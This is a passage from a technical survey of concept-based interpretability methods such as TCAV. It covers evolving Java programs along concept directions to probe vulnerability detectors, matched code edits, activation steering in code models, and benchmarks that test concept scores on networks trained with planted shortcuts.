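An image editor can change the classifier's output without changing any concept, by smoothing textures or leaving artifacts. The simplest control is to pass the image through the same editor or generator without asking for a change. If the logit is 6.0 for the original, 5.2 after this pass and 4.0 after removing the concept, the concept accounts for only 1.2 of the 2.0 drop. Another control is an irrelevant edit of similar size in a similar place, such as recolouring a bag next to the car when the concept is the car. Putting the concept back should reverse most of the change in output. If two editors produce different effects, at least one of them is probably changing something besides the concept.

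An adversarial example is a picture with small changes chosen to fool one classifier, usually without altering anything a person would name. Ordinary edits are unlikely to produce one by accident, because the editor has no access to the classifier. Classifier-guided diffusion and evolutionary search use the classifier's output, so their results need a stricter check. The tester can describe the supposed concept in words and have a separate editor make that change in other pictures. If the classifier's output changes in the same way, the concept is a good explanation. If it doesn't, and the effect also disappears when the generated image is slightly blurred or resized, the effect probably depended on fine pixel patterns.

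Asking people to name what changed between the two pictures, without telling them which concept is being tested, is more informative than trying the picture on another network. A shortcut may be specific to one network because of its training data, while some adversarial examples fool several networks. If people see no difference, or name different things, the tester has found a weakness in the classifier but has not yet shown that it relies on a concept.

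## Evolving source code along a concept direction

A search can make small changes to an image generator's latent vector, and nearly every change still produces an image. Source code consists of discrete tokens whose order must follow a grammar, so a search over programs needs a different kind of genome.

### Why a step in the activations gives no program

A code model first replaces each token with a vector of numbers, called an embedding. A gradient shows how to change these vectors to raise a logit, but the changed vectors usually fall between the embeddings of real tokens, so they don't correspond to any program. Saletta and Ferretti's *A Grammar-based Evolutionary Approach for Assessing Deep Neural Source Code Classifiers* gives this as a reason to search over source code directly. Rounding each vector to the nearest token doesn't solve the problem, because the result may break the grammar.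 For example, replacing the plus sign in `x = y + 1;` with a closing bracket gives text that doesn't compile. A step along a concept direction in an inner layer is even harder to translate back into code, because it can change all 524,288 activations at once.

Source code tokens are discrete, but the network's activations are continuous, so a tester can compute concept sensitivity at an inner layer as with images. Code needs its own method only when the tester wants to edit a program so that it contains more or less of the concept.

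### Two detectors and four concepts

In *Do Neural Transformers Learn Human-Defined Concepts?*, Ferretti and Saletta searched for such programs to test two vulnerability detectors. Both were CuBERT models pre-trained on Java and then trained on methods from the Juliet Test Suite, the US National Security Agency's collection of programs with known flaws. One detector looks for division by zero (CWE-369) and the other for memory allocation with an excessive size (CWE-789). CWE is the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of software flaws.

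The safe training methods came from files about other flaws, so they did not include the repaired versions of the division and allocation methods. This may have made the task too easy, because a detector could do well by flagging any method that divides by a variable, whether or not the variable can be zero.

The study tested four concepts:

- a cast to integer
- at least 12 square brackets, a sign of frequent access to arrays
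- cyclomatic complexity above ten
- a "many-to-many" method, which takes at least one array and returns an array.

Ferretti and Saletta expected casts and brackets, but not the other two concepts, to matter to a person looking for these flaws. They also assigned random labels to methods as a control. According to the published reviews, they added this control after a reviewer asked for more baselines.

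For each concept, they fitted a linear support vector machine at each of the 24 layers. The article's description of the experiments gives the sample size as 100 methods with the concept and 100 without, but its results give 1,000 of each. The larger sample would reduce the sampling error in the directions.

Accuracy for casts, averaged over ten runs, was between 80% and 90% depending on the layer, compared with 91% for complexity and 50% for random labels. Ferretti and Saletta probably measured accuracy on methods outside the training sample, because with so many dimensions a classifier could fit the training methods even if their labels were random. For each concept, they ran the search on the layer with the most accurate classifier.

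### How a genome becomes a program

Grammatical evolution represents a program as a list of whole numbers that choose among the rules of a grammar. Saletta, in *Artificial Intelligence for Program Comprehension*, a doctoral thesis, illustrates it with the genome 14, 7, 5, 12, 3, 9, which decodes to the formula `z+x`. These rules give that result:

| Symbol | Option 0 | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
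|---|---|---|---|---|
| expr | expr op expr | var | | |
| op | `+` | `-` | `*` | `:` |
| var | `x` | `y` | `z` | |

Decoding starts with expr and always replaces the leftmost symbol that still has options. The algorithm divides the next number in the genome by the number of options, and the remainder selects one:

| Number | Symbol to replace | Remainder | Formula so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | expr | 14 mod 2 = 0 | expr op expr |
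| 7 | expr | 7 mod 2 = 1 | var op expr |
| 5 | var | 5 mod 3 = 2 | `z` op expr |
| 12 | op | 12 mod 4 = 0 | `z+` expr |
| 3 | expr | 3 mod 2 = 1 | `z+` var |
| 9 | var | 9 mod 3 = 0 | `z+x` |

The result always follows the grammar, but a small mutation can change it completely. If 14 becomes 15, the first `expr` turns into a single variable, the 7 selects `y`, and the algorithm ignores the other four numbers. Changing 14 to 16 instead has no effect on the result.

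Ferretti and Saletta used a variant called dynamic structured grammatical evolution, which reduces both problems by keeping a separate list of choices for each symbol. For `z+x`, the lists are `[0, 1, 1]` for expr, `[0]` for op, and `[2, 0]` for var. Changing the op entry to 1 gives `z-x`. Crossover exchanges whole lists, so combining `z+x` with the op list from `y*x` gives `z*x`. Some mutations are still drastic. For example, changing the first expr entry to 1 reduces the formula to `z`.

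The experiments used a simplified Java grammar with the constructs the concepts require. A second version inserted the flaw that the detector is meant to find into every program.

### Concept distance as fitness

The fitness function was the signed distance from the concept's hyperplane. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$, this is

$$F(x)=\frac{w\cdot f(x)+b}{\lVert w\rVert}=v\cdot f(x)+\frac{b}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

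Raising the fitness therefore moves the program's activations along the concept direction. Unlike changing the activations directly, the search reaches only activations that some text in the grammar produces.

Each search had a population of 200 programs and ran for 12 generations. The four best programs in each generation passed unchanged to the next, and the probabilities of crossover and mutation were 0.9 and 0.1. For every detector and concept, Ferretti and Saletta ran two searches. One raised the fitness of programs from the ordinary grammar, which they assumed to be safe. The other lowered the fitness of programs from the grammar that inserts the flaw, which they assumed to be vulnerable. This made 16 experiments, each with about 2,200 different programs. They split each experiment's programs into a high-fitness half and a low-fitness half, and measured the detector's accuracy on each.

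They also calculated a simpler score without evolution. From the dataset, they took 100 vulnerable methods that the detector had classified correctly and counted how many lay on the concept's side of the hyperplane:

| Detector | Cast | Brackets | Complexity | Many-to-many | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive allocation | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Division by zero | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

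The next table converts the accuracies on evolved programs into the share of programs that the detector classified as vulnerable, so that a higher number means the same thing in every column. "Strong" and "weak" refer to the halves with high and low fitness.

| Detector and concept | Assumed safe, strong | Assumed safe, weak | Assumed vulnerable, strong | Assumed vulnerable, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
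| Allocation: cast | 0% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Allocation: brackets | 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Allocation: complexity | 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Allocation: many-to-many | 50% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Division: cast | 70% | 40% | 20% | about 0% |
| Division: brackets | 60% | 40% | 20% | about 0% |
| Division: complexity | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Division: many-to-many | 80% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

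Ferretti and Saletta conclude that complexity does not affect the division detector, but that the other concepts make it more likely to classify a program as vulnerable. They find that the concepts affect the allocation detector less, and they single out its many-to-many result as an anomaly.

The two measures mostly give conflicting results. For the allocation detector, casts have the maximum score of 1.00, yet a stronger cast signal lowered the share of safe programs classified as vulnerable from 20% to 0%. Many-to-many has a low score for both detectors, but strengthening its signal raised that share by 20 and 30 percentage points. Complexity scores 0.82 for the division detector, but strengthening its signal had no visible effect. The results are clearly consistent only for casts and brackets in the division detector. Some of the gaps are uncertain because the article rounds accuracies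 to one decimal place, so a reported difference of 10 points could be anything from almost 0 to almost 20.

### A count without a derivative

Ferretti and Saletta describe the score from real methods as similar to TCAV, but its formula contains no derivative. For the set $X$ of 100 vulnerable methods, it is

$$\frac{|\{x\in X:F(x)>0\}|}{|X|}.$$

The fitness $F$ depends on $f$ and the hyperplane, but not on $h$. The detector's output is used only to select $X$. Suppose every vulnerable method contains both a division and a cast, and the detector's logit depends only on the division. The score for casts would be 1, although the sensitivity to casts would be zero. The score therefore has the same limitation as TCAR, which measures how much of a class falls inside a concept region.

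Showing even an association between casts and vulnerability requires comparing the score for vulnerable methods with the score for safe ones. If 95% of safe methods also lay on the cast side, a score of 0.95 for vulnerable methods would not be evidence of an association. The article gives scores only for vulnerable methods.

The test with random labels also provides only limited evidence. Juliet's methods resemble one another, so a single random hyperplane could put nearly all the vulnerable ones on the same side. As with TCAV, a tester would need to see how much the results vary over many random labellings to know whether 0.58 or 0.26 is unusual.

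Computing an actual TCAV score for the same 100 methods would take little extra work. The score would still depend on the quality of the direction, but it would measure how the output responds to changes along that direction.

### What else changes during evolution

The test on evolved programs does record the output, so it could in principle show whether the classifier relies on the concept. But programs with a strong signal differ from those with a weak signal in other ways too. A search for complex programs will probably also make them longer and more deeply nested. When a search raises the fitness, the low half tends to contain early, nearly random programs, and the high half tends to contain later programs descended from a few successful parents. The roughly 1,100 programs in each half are therefore far from independent.

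The search can also satisfy the linear classifier without adding the concept. The classifier for casts misclassifies 10–20% of methods, and a search for high fitness favours methods that it wrongly classifies as containing casts. Checking whether the concept was added is easier in code than in images, because a parser can count casts, brackets and branches exactly. The article reports the fitness of the evolved programs but not these counts.

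In one experiment, Ferretti and Saletta evolved programs with an excessive allocation to lower their cast fitness, but no program reached even a slightly negative value. All 100 real methods with this flaw had also been on the cast side. The direction may therefore partly represent the flaw itself, or code that usually accompanies it.

The labels are another weakness. Ferretti and Saletta infer them from the grammar and note that the programs are meaningless and may not compile. A program that never runs is neither safe nor vulnerable in the usual sense, so it is hard to call a prediction about it wrong, though one can still observe that the prediction changed. More seriously, a detector may respond differently to meaningless programs than to real ones.

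The division detector seems to have had this problem. It classified 30–80% of the programs without an inserted flaw as vulnerable, but at most 30% of those with one. The inserted division by zero may not resemble the examples in Juliet. The search may also explain the difference, because the programs without the flaw always came from a search that raised the fitness, and those with the flaw came from a search that lowered it. Testing the two missing combinations would distinguish between these explanations, but it would take 16 more experiments.

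The allocation detector classified every program with the inserted flaw as vulnerable, so its predictions for these programs could not show whether a concept raised the logit further. Recording the logit would avoid this problem.

### Edits that change one construct

The most direct repair is a matched edit to a real method. Suppose a Java method contains `int n = k;`, where `k` is already an integer. The tester makes two versions:

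- $x_{\text{cast}}$, with `int n = (int) k;`
- $x_{\text{control}}$, with `int n = (k);`

Both compile and behave exactly like the original, so its label still applies. The effect of the cast on the "vulnerable" logit is

$$h_{\text{vuln}}(f(x_{\text{cast}}))-h_{\text{vuln}}(f(x_{\text{control}})),$$

averaged over many methods. The control accounts for the extra brackets.

A redundant cast may affect a detector's output less than one that turns a decimal number into an integer. To test the second kind, the tester can replace `(int) d` with `Double.valueOf(d).intValue()`, which gives the same result without a cast. This replacement also adds tokens, so the test needs a control that adds a similar call but keeps the cast.

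Complexity is also fairly easy to change. The tester can add conditions that are never true and compare the effect with that of adding lines without branches. Many-to-many is much harder to change, because changing the return type changes what the method does.

Evolution could still suggest concepts or unusual combinations to test, provided it has suitable controls:

| Problem | Control |
|---|---|
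| The search itself changes predictions | Run the same search along directions fitted to random labels |
| The flaw and the direction of the search change together | Raise and lower the fitness with both grammars |
| Fitness rises without the concept | Count the construct with a parser |
| Programs differ in length or generation | Compare programs matched on both |
| Programs share ancestors | Repeat the search from new starting populations and compare whole runs |
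| Programs have no clear label | Start from real methods and allow only edits that preserve behaviour |

In *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) used matched edits to test five vulnerability detectors for C code. They wrote rules to find ten kinds of flaw in a public dataset, then made edits that either preserved a flaw or removed it. For example, one program in the dataset reserves 10 bytes and then copies 10 integers into them. Changing `ALLOCA(10)` to `ALLOCA(10*sizeof(int))` reserves enough memory and removes the flaw. For 363 of the 6,525 files, they checked by hand that the edits had the intended effect.

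On average, only about 2% of the edits that preserved the flaw changed a prediction. However, about 84% of the edits that removed it left the prediction at "vulnerable". Das and colleagues conclude that most of the predictions did not depend on the flaw.

Edits that removed the flaw changed about 16% of predictions, eight times as many as edits that preserved it. The flaw therefore probably had some influence, though usually too little to decide the prediction. Measuring changes in the logits could reveal smaller effects, and matching the two kinds of edit for size would make the comparison fairer.

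Das and colleagues also added code unrelated to the flaw, such as a print statement or a condition that is never true. This lowered recall (the share of vulnerable programs detected) by up to 29% for detectors that work on a graph of the program. Such additions are useful for testing what a detector relies on because they do not change the correct label.

*VISION* (2025) trains a vulnerability detector on matched edits as well as the original code. A language model produces the edits by making minimal changes that turn a vulnerable example into a safe one, or the reverse. This is meant to make the detector rely less on patterns that merely accompany the flaw.

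### Earlier work on neurons and decision boundaries

Before using whole layers, the same researchers worked with single neurons. In the thesis, Saletta tested 330 neurons of an autoencoder, a network trained only to compress and reconstruct its input. The input was a list of 300 numbers representing a Java method. Each neuron served as a classifier that gave a positive result when its activation exceeded a threshold, and Saletta kept the best of ten thresholds.

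The best neuron recognised high cyclomatic complexity with 84% accuracy using one way of turning methods into numbers, and 81% using another. The best neurons for random labels reached 52% and 54%, so choosing the best of many neurons does not explain the result. The autoencoder had no classification task, so this is another case of a network encoding a concept it does not need for classification.

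In *Towards the evolutionary assessment of neural transformers trained on source code*, Saletta and Ferretti (2022) then evolved programs to strengthen or weaken the activations of neurons in which a concept appeared. Using one neuron's activation as the fitness function is the special case in which the concept direction has a single nonzero entry. A whole layer can represent a concept spread over many neurons, but the linear classifier can then also fit many more accidental patterns.

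In their study of decision boundaries, Saletta and Ferretti evolved programs without using a concept direction. They used three CuBERT models that check Python code for a wrongly used variable, swapped operands or a wrong operator. The fitness was the model's output, a probability between 0 and 1, and they evolved programs towards 0, 1 or 0.5. The search reached its target in each case.

Starting from programs near 0.5, they then ran a short search that mutated only selected symbols of the grammar, for up to five steps. The average changes in output included these:

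| Symbol that could change | Variable misuse | Swapped operands | Wrong operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable name | 0.352 | 0.225 | 0.085 |
| Whole number | 0.148 | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| Arithmetic operator | 0.214 | 0.125 | 0.062 |
| Comparison operator | 0.223 | 0.020 | 0.202 |

The model that detects misused variables was most sensitive to variable names, as one would expect. The wrong-operator model responded more to comparisons than to arithmetic, which Saletta and Ferretti suggest may be a bias from training. This is less certain because, when they mutated arithmetic operators in a single step without selecting the best results, the same model's output changed by 0.259 on average, compared with 0.146 for variable names.

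These mutations are closer to matched edits than the later search along concept directions is, because they restrict which part of the program can change. But they can alter what the program does, and these artificial programs have no correct answer to compare with. Starting near a probability of 0.5 also makes the effects look large, because a given change in the logit changes the probability most there.

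### Concept directions in newer code models

Recent work mostly estimates directions from pairs of programs. An early example, *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024), combines matched edits with a step in the activations. It studies language models that fill in the type of a variable. Lucchetti and Guha renamed variables and types or removed other type annotations, without changing what the program does, until the model predicted the wrong type. In one Python program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from the correct `dict` to `Repository`.

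They then averaged the differences in activations between the original and edited programs and added this average to the activations for new edited programs. In the smaller of two models, this corrected 90% of the errors caused by renaming types in Python and 75% in TypeScript. Directions computed from one language also corrected errors in the other.

Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the edits hide the fact that the model's task is to predict a type, and that adding the direction restores this information. The renaming experiment shows that the model can depend on names, but not how often it does, because the researchers kept editing each program until the model failed and discarded the programs on which it never failed.

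Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, estimated a direction for secure code in code-generating language models. They showed a model secure and insecure versions of the same code as answers A and B, in random order so that the letter would not affect the direction, and recorded its activations for each answer. The difference between the mean activations for secure and insecure answers stabilized after about 50 pairs.

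In Llama3.1-8B, a general language model, adding this direction in layers 13–15 made the model choose the secure answer more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Adding or subtracting it in early and late layers had little effect. The model was easier to push towards insecure code than towards secure code. The direction also affected the code the model wrote. In one example, subtracting it produced a database query that inserted user input directly into the command, while adding it produced a query that passed the input separately, which prevents the input from acting as a command.

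The security directions for Python, C++ and Java had cosine similarities of 0.58–0.95, depending on the model and the pair of languages. Their similarity to a direction for correct code was much lower, at 0.02–0.44 for Python. At the upper end of that range, a step towards security would also move the activations noticeably towards correctness, so a tester should measure both properties of the output. Wendlinger and colleagues did test whether the code works.

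*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (October 2026) used real C programs from before and after a security fix. In eight code models, it estimated a vulnerability direction as the difference of means. In 87–88% of new pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than the repaired one. Directions estimated from one kind of flaw also correctly ordered an average of 83.9% of pairs with other kinds. Yet, as described earlier, a linear classifier for single programs achieved an AUROC of at most 0.648.

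A rough calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose a vulnerable program lies further along the direction than a safe one by $\mu$ on average. Let the gap have a standard deviation of $s_p$ for two versions of the same program and $s_u$ for unrelated programs. If the gaps are normally distributed and both results describe the same direction, then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s_p}\right)=0.875,\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s_u}\right)=0.648,$$

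which gives $\mu/s_p\approx1.15$ and $\mu/s_u\approx0.38$. The gap therefore varies only about a third as much within a pair as between unrelated programs. Since the precision of an average depends on the variance, one matched pair is worth about nine unrelated pairs for estimating $\mu$. This is a further argument for matched edits over comparisons between halves of an evolved population.

The direction may still represent something other than vulnerability, such as program length. In one dataset, the vulnerable versions were 20% longer on average. Adjusting for length left the AUROC for single programs almost unchanged, but this does not directly test the ordering of pairs.

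A harder problem is that the direction could represent programmers' edits in general, since every pair consists of code before and after a repair. Pairs from edits that only reorganise code would help test this, but the study found just one suitable dataset, with 16 C++ examples. It also leaves steering along the direction to future work, so its results show that the models encode a difference between the two versions, but not that their outputs depend on it.

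## Testing the scores on models whose reliance is known

To check a concept score, a tester needs a classifier whose reliance on the concept is known. It is unknown for most classifiers, but a tester can train one for which it is known by controlling the training data. Suppose a network learns to sort X-rays into two classes, and the tester adds a hospital tag to some of them. If the tag predicts the class and the tester scrambles the rest of each image, an accurate network must use the tag, because nothing else predicts the class. If the bones and the tag both predict the class, the network may use either or both. If the tag is equally common in both classes, the network gains nothing by using it. The tester trains a network on each dataset and checks whether the score for "tag" differs between these cases.

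When two features predict the class, the training data alone do not determine what a network uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label from those that influence the model's prediction. A concept score should match the features that influence the prediction, so the tester has to measure the network's reliance on each feature after training it.

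### What such a test needs

A useful test includes one network that clearly relies on the concept (a positive control) and one that does not (a negative control). The concept should appear in the test pictures for both, because otherwise a score that only detects the concept would pass. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) builds a negative control by making an unused feature correlate with the target only in the test data. The model cannot have learned this correlation, so an explanation that gives the feature more weight reflects the data rather than the model.

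A score that could only say "yes" or "no" would pass both controls, so the test also needs networks with intermediate reliance. Suppose a tag matches the class with probability $q$ and is unrelated to the rest of the picture once the class is known. For a classifier that makes the best possible use of the tag, switching it from one class's tag to the other's changes the log-odds by

$$2\log\frac{q}{1-q},$$

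which is 0 for $q=0.5$, 1.7 for $q=0.7$ and 4.4 for $q=0.9$. Real networks can be far from this ideal, as Hermann and Lampinen's colour-preferring networks show. Varying $q$ is therefore a way to produce different degrees of reliance, but it does not measure them.

The measurement of reliance should be independent of the score, so it should not use the concept direction. It should also include pictures in which the planted concept and the real content indicate different classes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment that added a patch to a varying share of the dog pictures in a training set. As that share grew, the network became less accurate on dogs without the patch and on ships with it. The ships are the more informative test, because a network that had learned both the patch and the dogs could still recognise a dog without the patch.

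### Captions on zebras, cabs and cucumbers

In the caption experiment, Kim and colleagues wrote the class name at the bottom of each picture, then replaced each caption with a random word with probability $p$. They trained four networks, each with a different value of $p$. For each class, they estimated an image direction from ordinary pictures and a caption direction from pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption. They used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions as an approximate measure of its true reliance on the image.

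For cabs, accuracy without captions was high, and the image concept had a higher TCAV score than the caption concept in all four networks. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the image concept. Kim and colleagues conclude that TCAV scores closely match the ground truth.

The evidence that TCAV scores match the networks' known reliance is thin. The TCAV paper charts the match for two of the three classes and gives no correlation. For cabs, a score that always ranked the picture above the caption would have done equally well. Only the cucumber class tested whether TCAV could rank the networks, and a random score would put four networks in the right order once in 24 tries.

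The measure of ground truth is also incomplete. High accuracy on images without captions shows that the network can classify them from the picture alone, but it might still rely on the caption whenever there is one. Testing it on a picture of a cab captioned "zebra" would show whether it does.

The 50 people who judged these networks from saliency maps answered correctly 52% of the time, little better than guessing. Each person judged one network, with either $p=0$ or $p=1$, in six tasks that covered three classes and two kinds of map. The two kinds of map never both led people to the right answer. Nobody in the study saw TCAV scores, so the study does not show that people would have done better with them.

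### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) made a larger test by pasting objects from one photograph collection into scenes from another. They combined ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene, making 1,000 pictures for each of the 100 combinations. They then trained one ResNet50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

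The two networks relied on different parts of the same pictures. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about what guessing would give, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. When grey replaced the scene, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8%. A good score should therefore give objects more importance in the object network than in the scene network. Of all the methods tested, TCAV showed the largest difference between the two networks, followed closely by Grad-CAM, a saliency method that works on the last convolutional layer.

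This is an easy test for TCAV because the concept "dog" is also one of the object network's classes. Almost any score that depended on the network's output would show that adding a dog raises the logit for "dog".

In a harder, graded version of the test, Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks. They pasted a dog into every picture of bamboo forests for the first network, bamboo forests and one other scene class for the second, and so on up to all ten classes. The dog identifies bamboo forests for the first network but becomes less useful as more classes include it, until it is useless for the tenth. To measure reliance, Yang and Kim removed the dogs from the test pictures of bamboo forests and recorded the fall in accuracy. Of all the methods, TCAV had the highest correlation with this fall, again just ahead of Grad-CAM.

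However, the models fell into two groups, with little gradation in reliance between them. When dogs appeared in one to six classes, removing them lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points. When dogs appeared in seven or more, the change ranged from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 1. The test set probably had only about 100 pictures of bamboo forests, so each accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points, and the differences within the first group may well be noise.

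A high correlation is easy to reach with such data. A score with one value for the first six networks and a lower value for the other four would have a correlation of 0.97 with the fall in accuracy. A score that fell by the same amount with every extra class, without using the network, would reach 0.87. The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish strong reliance from no reliance, but weak evidence that it can measure intermediate degrees of reliance.

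### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

In these experiments, the tester knew which concept to try. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also studied what happens when the tester doesn't know. In their main task, models trained on 12,282 X-rays of children's hands sorted such images into five age groups. They added one of three shortcuts to the pre-puberty group: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

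They then measured reliance by adding the shortcut to new pictures. If $A_j(x)$ is the picture $x$ with the shortcut for class $j$ added, and $\hat y$ is the predicted class, their spurious score is

$$P\bigl(\hat y(A_j(x))=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq j\bigr).$$

For example, if a network assigns 100 untagged pictures to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 90 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as relying on a shortcut if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts. They trained five networks for each condition.

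The TCAV concepts were the three shortcuts and six parts of the hand that radiologists examine, including the wrist and finger joints. A radiologist annotated 325 pictures for each part. The researchers refitted each direction 100 times and compared the resulting concept rankings with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, at a significance level of 0.05.

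When the shortcut was among the concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It gave no false alarms for the normal networks in the tag experiment. Saliency maps were worse at avoiding false alarms. For tagged pictures, their similarity to an ideal map of the tag (where 1 is an exact match) was 0.65–0.81 when the network relied on the tag and still 0.46–0.61 when it did not.

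When the comparison included only the parts of the hand, the test found no significant difference between normal networks and those with any of the three shortcuts. A tester who did not think of the tag would have had no warning. The rankings may still have differed, because Adebayo and colleagues report only whether the test was significant, not the size of any difference.

It also does not show that the scores for the hand were wrong. A network can rely on the tag when a picture has one and on the wrist when it does not, so its sensitivity to the wrist in untagged pictures does not have to change. The limitation applies to any test of named concepts, however accurate.

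A study with 200 people gave a similar result. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and some of them received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
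| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the model with the shortcut. Without the warning, all three kinds of explanation still made people more cautious, lowering the model's median rating from 4 to 3.

Adebayo and colleagues tried to find concepts automatically with the segmentation step of ACE, a method that cuts pictures into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. This step isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures and did not work for stripes or blur. Finding unnamed shortcuts is still an active research problem, and *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses shortcuts that also vary from picture to picture.

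### A newer test with less favourable results

Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, also co-wrote the pasted-object and bone-age studies. A result less favourable to TCAV comes from Tokas, Nair and colleagues, who developed a competing method. Their paper *Hide and Seek* (October 2026) proposes hiding the region of a picture that shows a concept and measuring the change in the class probability. It compares this method with TCAV in two experiments.

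One experiment used natural concepts, such as eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities. For the truth, they blacked out the concept's region in 100 pictures and averaged the change in probability. They then calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and this truth over all pairs of class and concept, for three networks on each dataset:

| Dataset | Pairs | TCAV | Hide and Seek |
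|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 52 | 0.19–0.32 | 0.42–0.62 |
| Objects and scenes | 2,060 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.26–0.34 |

As Tokas and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison favours Hide and Seek because both the method and the ground truth rely on masking. The ground truth is also doubtful, since blacking out blond hair changes a picture more than blacking out dark hair, whatever the network relies on. On objects and scenes, even two procedures based on masking agreed only weakly. Still, correlations as low as 0.03 do not support using TCAV scores to rank many natural concepts by their effect.

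The other experiment was meant to avoid the overlap between method and truth. Tokas and colleagues added a block, in a different colour for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures in steps of 10%, and trained a network at each of the 11 rates. They expected ordinary concepts to become less important as the networks relied more on the block. They averaged the absolute scores of 26 concepts for faces and 103 for objects and scenes, and correlated this average with the gap between accuracy on clean pictures and on pictures with blocks. The correlations for Hide and Seek were 0.85 and 0.82. For TCAV they were 0.27 and −0.42, neither significant.

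This experiment provides little evidence about whether TCAV can detect the block, because it didn't include a TCAV score for the block. TCAV scores ignore the size of the sensitivities, so they would also stay the same if a network became half as sensitive to every ordinary concept. Comparing the average size of the sensitivities would have been fairer.

The accuracy gap also depends on how often blocks appear, not just on how much the network relies on them, because each network's validation set had blocks at the same rate as its training set. At a rate of 10%, the gap cannot exceed 10 points even if the network always follows the block. Testing all the networks on the same pictures, all with blocks, would remove this problem. Finally, with only 11 networks, a correlation of 0.27 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.75.

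### Different measures of truth

These studies do not all measure the same thing:

| Study | What counts as truth | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Accuracy without captions | A network that follows captions when they are there |
| Yang and Kim | Fall in accuracy without the object | Changes in the logits that leave the answer correct |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Share of predictions that switch to the shortcut's class | Effects too small to switch a prediction |
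| Tokas and colleagues, natural concepts | Change in probability after masking | The difference between removing a concept and adding a black patch |
| Tokas and colleagues, coloured blocks | Gap in accuracy with and without blocks | Reliance when few test pictures have a block |

The measure used by Adebayo and colleagues is the closest to reliance as defined at the start, because it compares each picture with an edited copy. Recording the logit as well would capture smaller effects. None of the measures directly matches the TCAV score, which depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. For a fairer comparison, a tester can compare the TCAV score with the share of pictures in which the edit raises the logit, and the average sensitivity with the average change in the logit.

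It is also possible to build known contributions into the network. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, describe image classifiers whose logits are exact sums over learned concepts:

$$h_k=\sum_i w_i(u)\,u_i.$$

Here $u_i$ is the activation of concept $i$, and its weight $w_i(u)$ can depend on all the concepts in the picture. These contributions add up exactly to the logit, but a concept's contribution need not equal the effect of removing it. For instance, a logit of $u_1u_2$ can be split into two equal halves, although removing either concept reduces the logit to zero. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also deleted concepts in order of importance. The logit fell faster when they ranked concepts by the built-in contributions than by other measures, such as gradients. Such a network could be used to test TCAV on concepts the network learned from ordinary photographs,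 with the effect of deletion as the ground truth.

### Checks without known reliance

Some evaluations disturb the input and check whether the explanation responds sensibly, without using a model whose reliance is known. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, July 2026) does this for explanations of retinal photographs that report three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. The reports came from either MedSAM, a network that outlines structures in medical images, or a vision-language model.

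They divided each of 40 photographs into about seven regions and made 50 copies with different regions blacked out. For each copy, they recorded how much the reported strength of each concept changed. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the size of this change and how strongly the masking affected the concept's region. For vessels, this correlation was 0.57–0.71 for the vision-language model, depending on the dataset and the weighting of the copies, and 0.13–0.51 for MedSAM. They also trained a simpler model to predict the changes from the pattern of masked regions. It explained 85% of the variance for MedSAM and 51% for the vision-language model.

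These numbers show whether the reported strength of "vessels" depends on the part of the picture with vessels, and how predictable that strength is. The experiment included no diagnostic classifier, so it cannot show whether a diagnosis depends on vessels. In the terms used earlier, it is a causal test of encoding.

To test stability, they added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs and counted it as a strength if the explanation stayed the same. An unchanged explanation is right if the classifier ignores the logo, but would be a serious error if the classifier relies on it. Testers who don't know which kind of classifier they have cannot tell whether a stable explanation is a good one. Such checks can still help them reject a concept detector that responds to the wrong part of the picture before they use it to explain anything.

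### From planted concepts to natural ones

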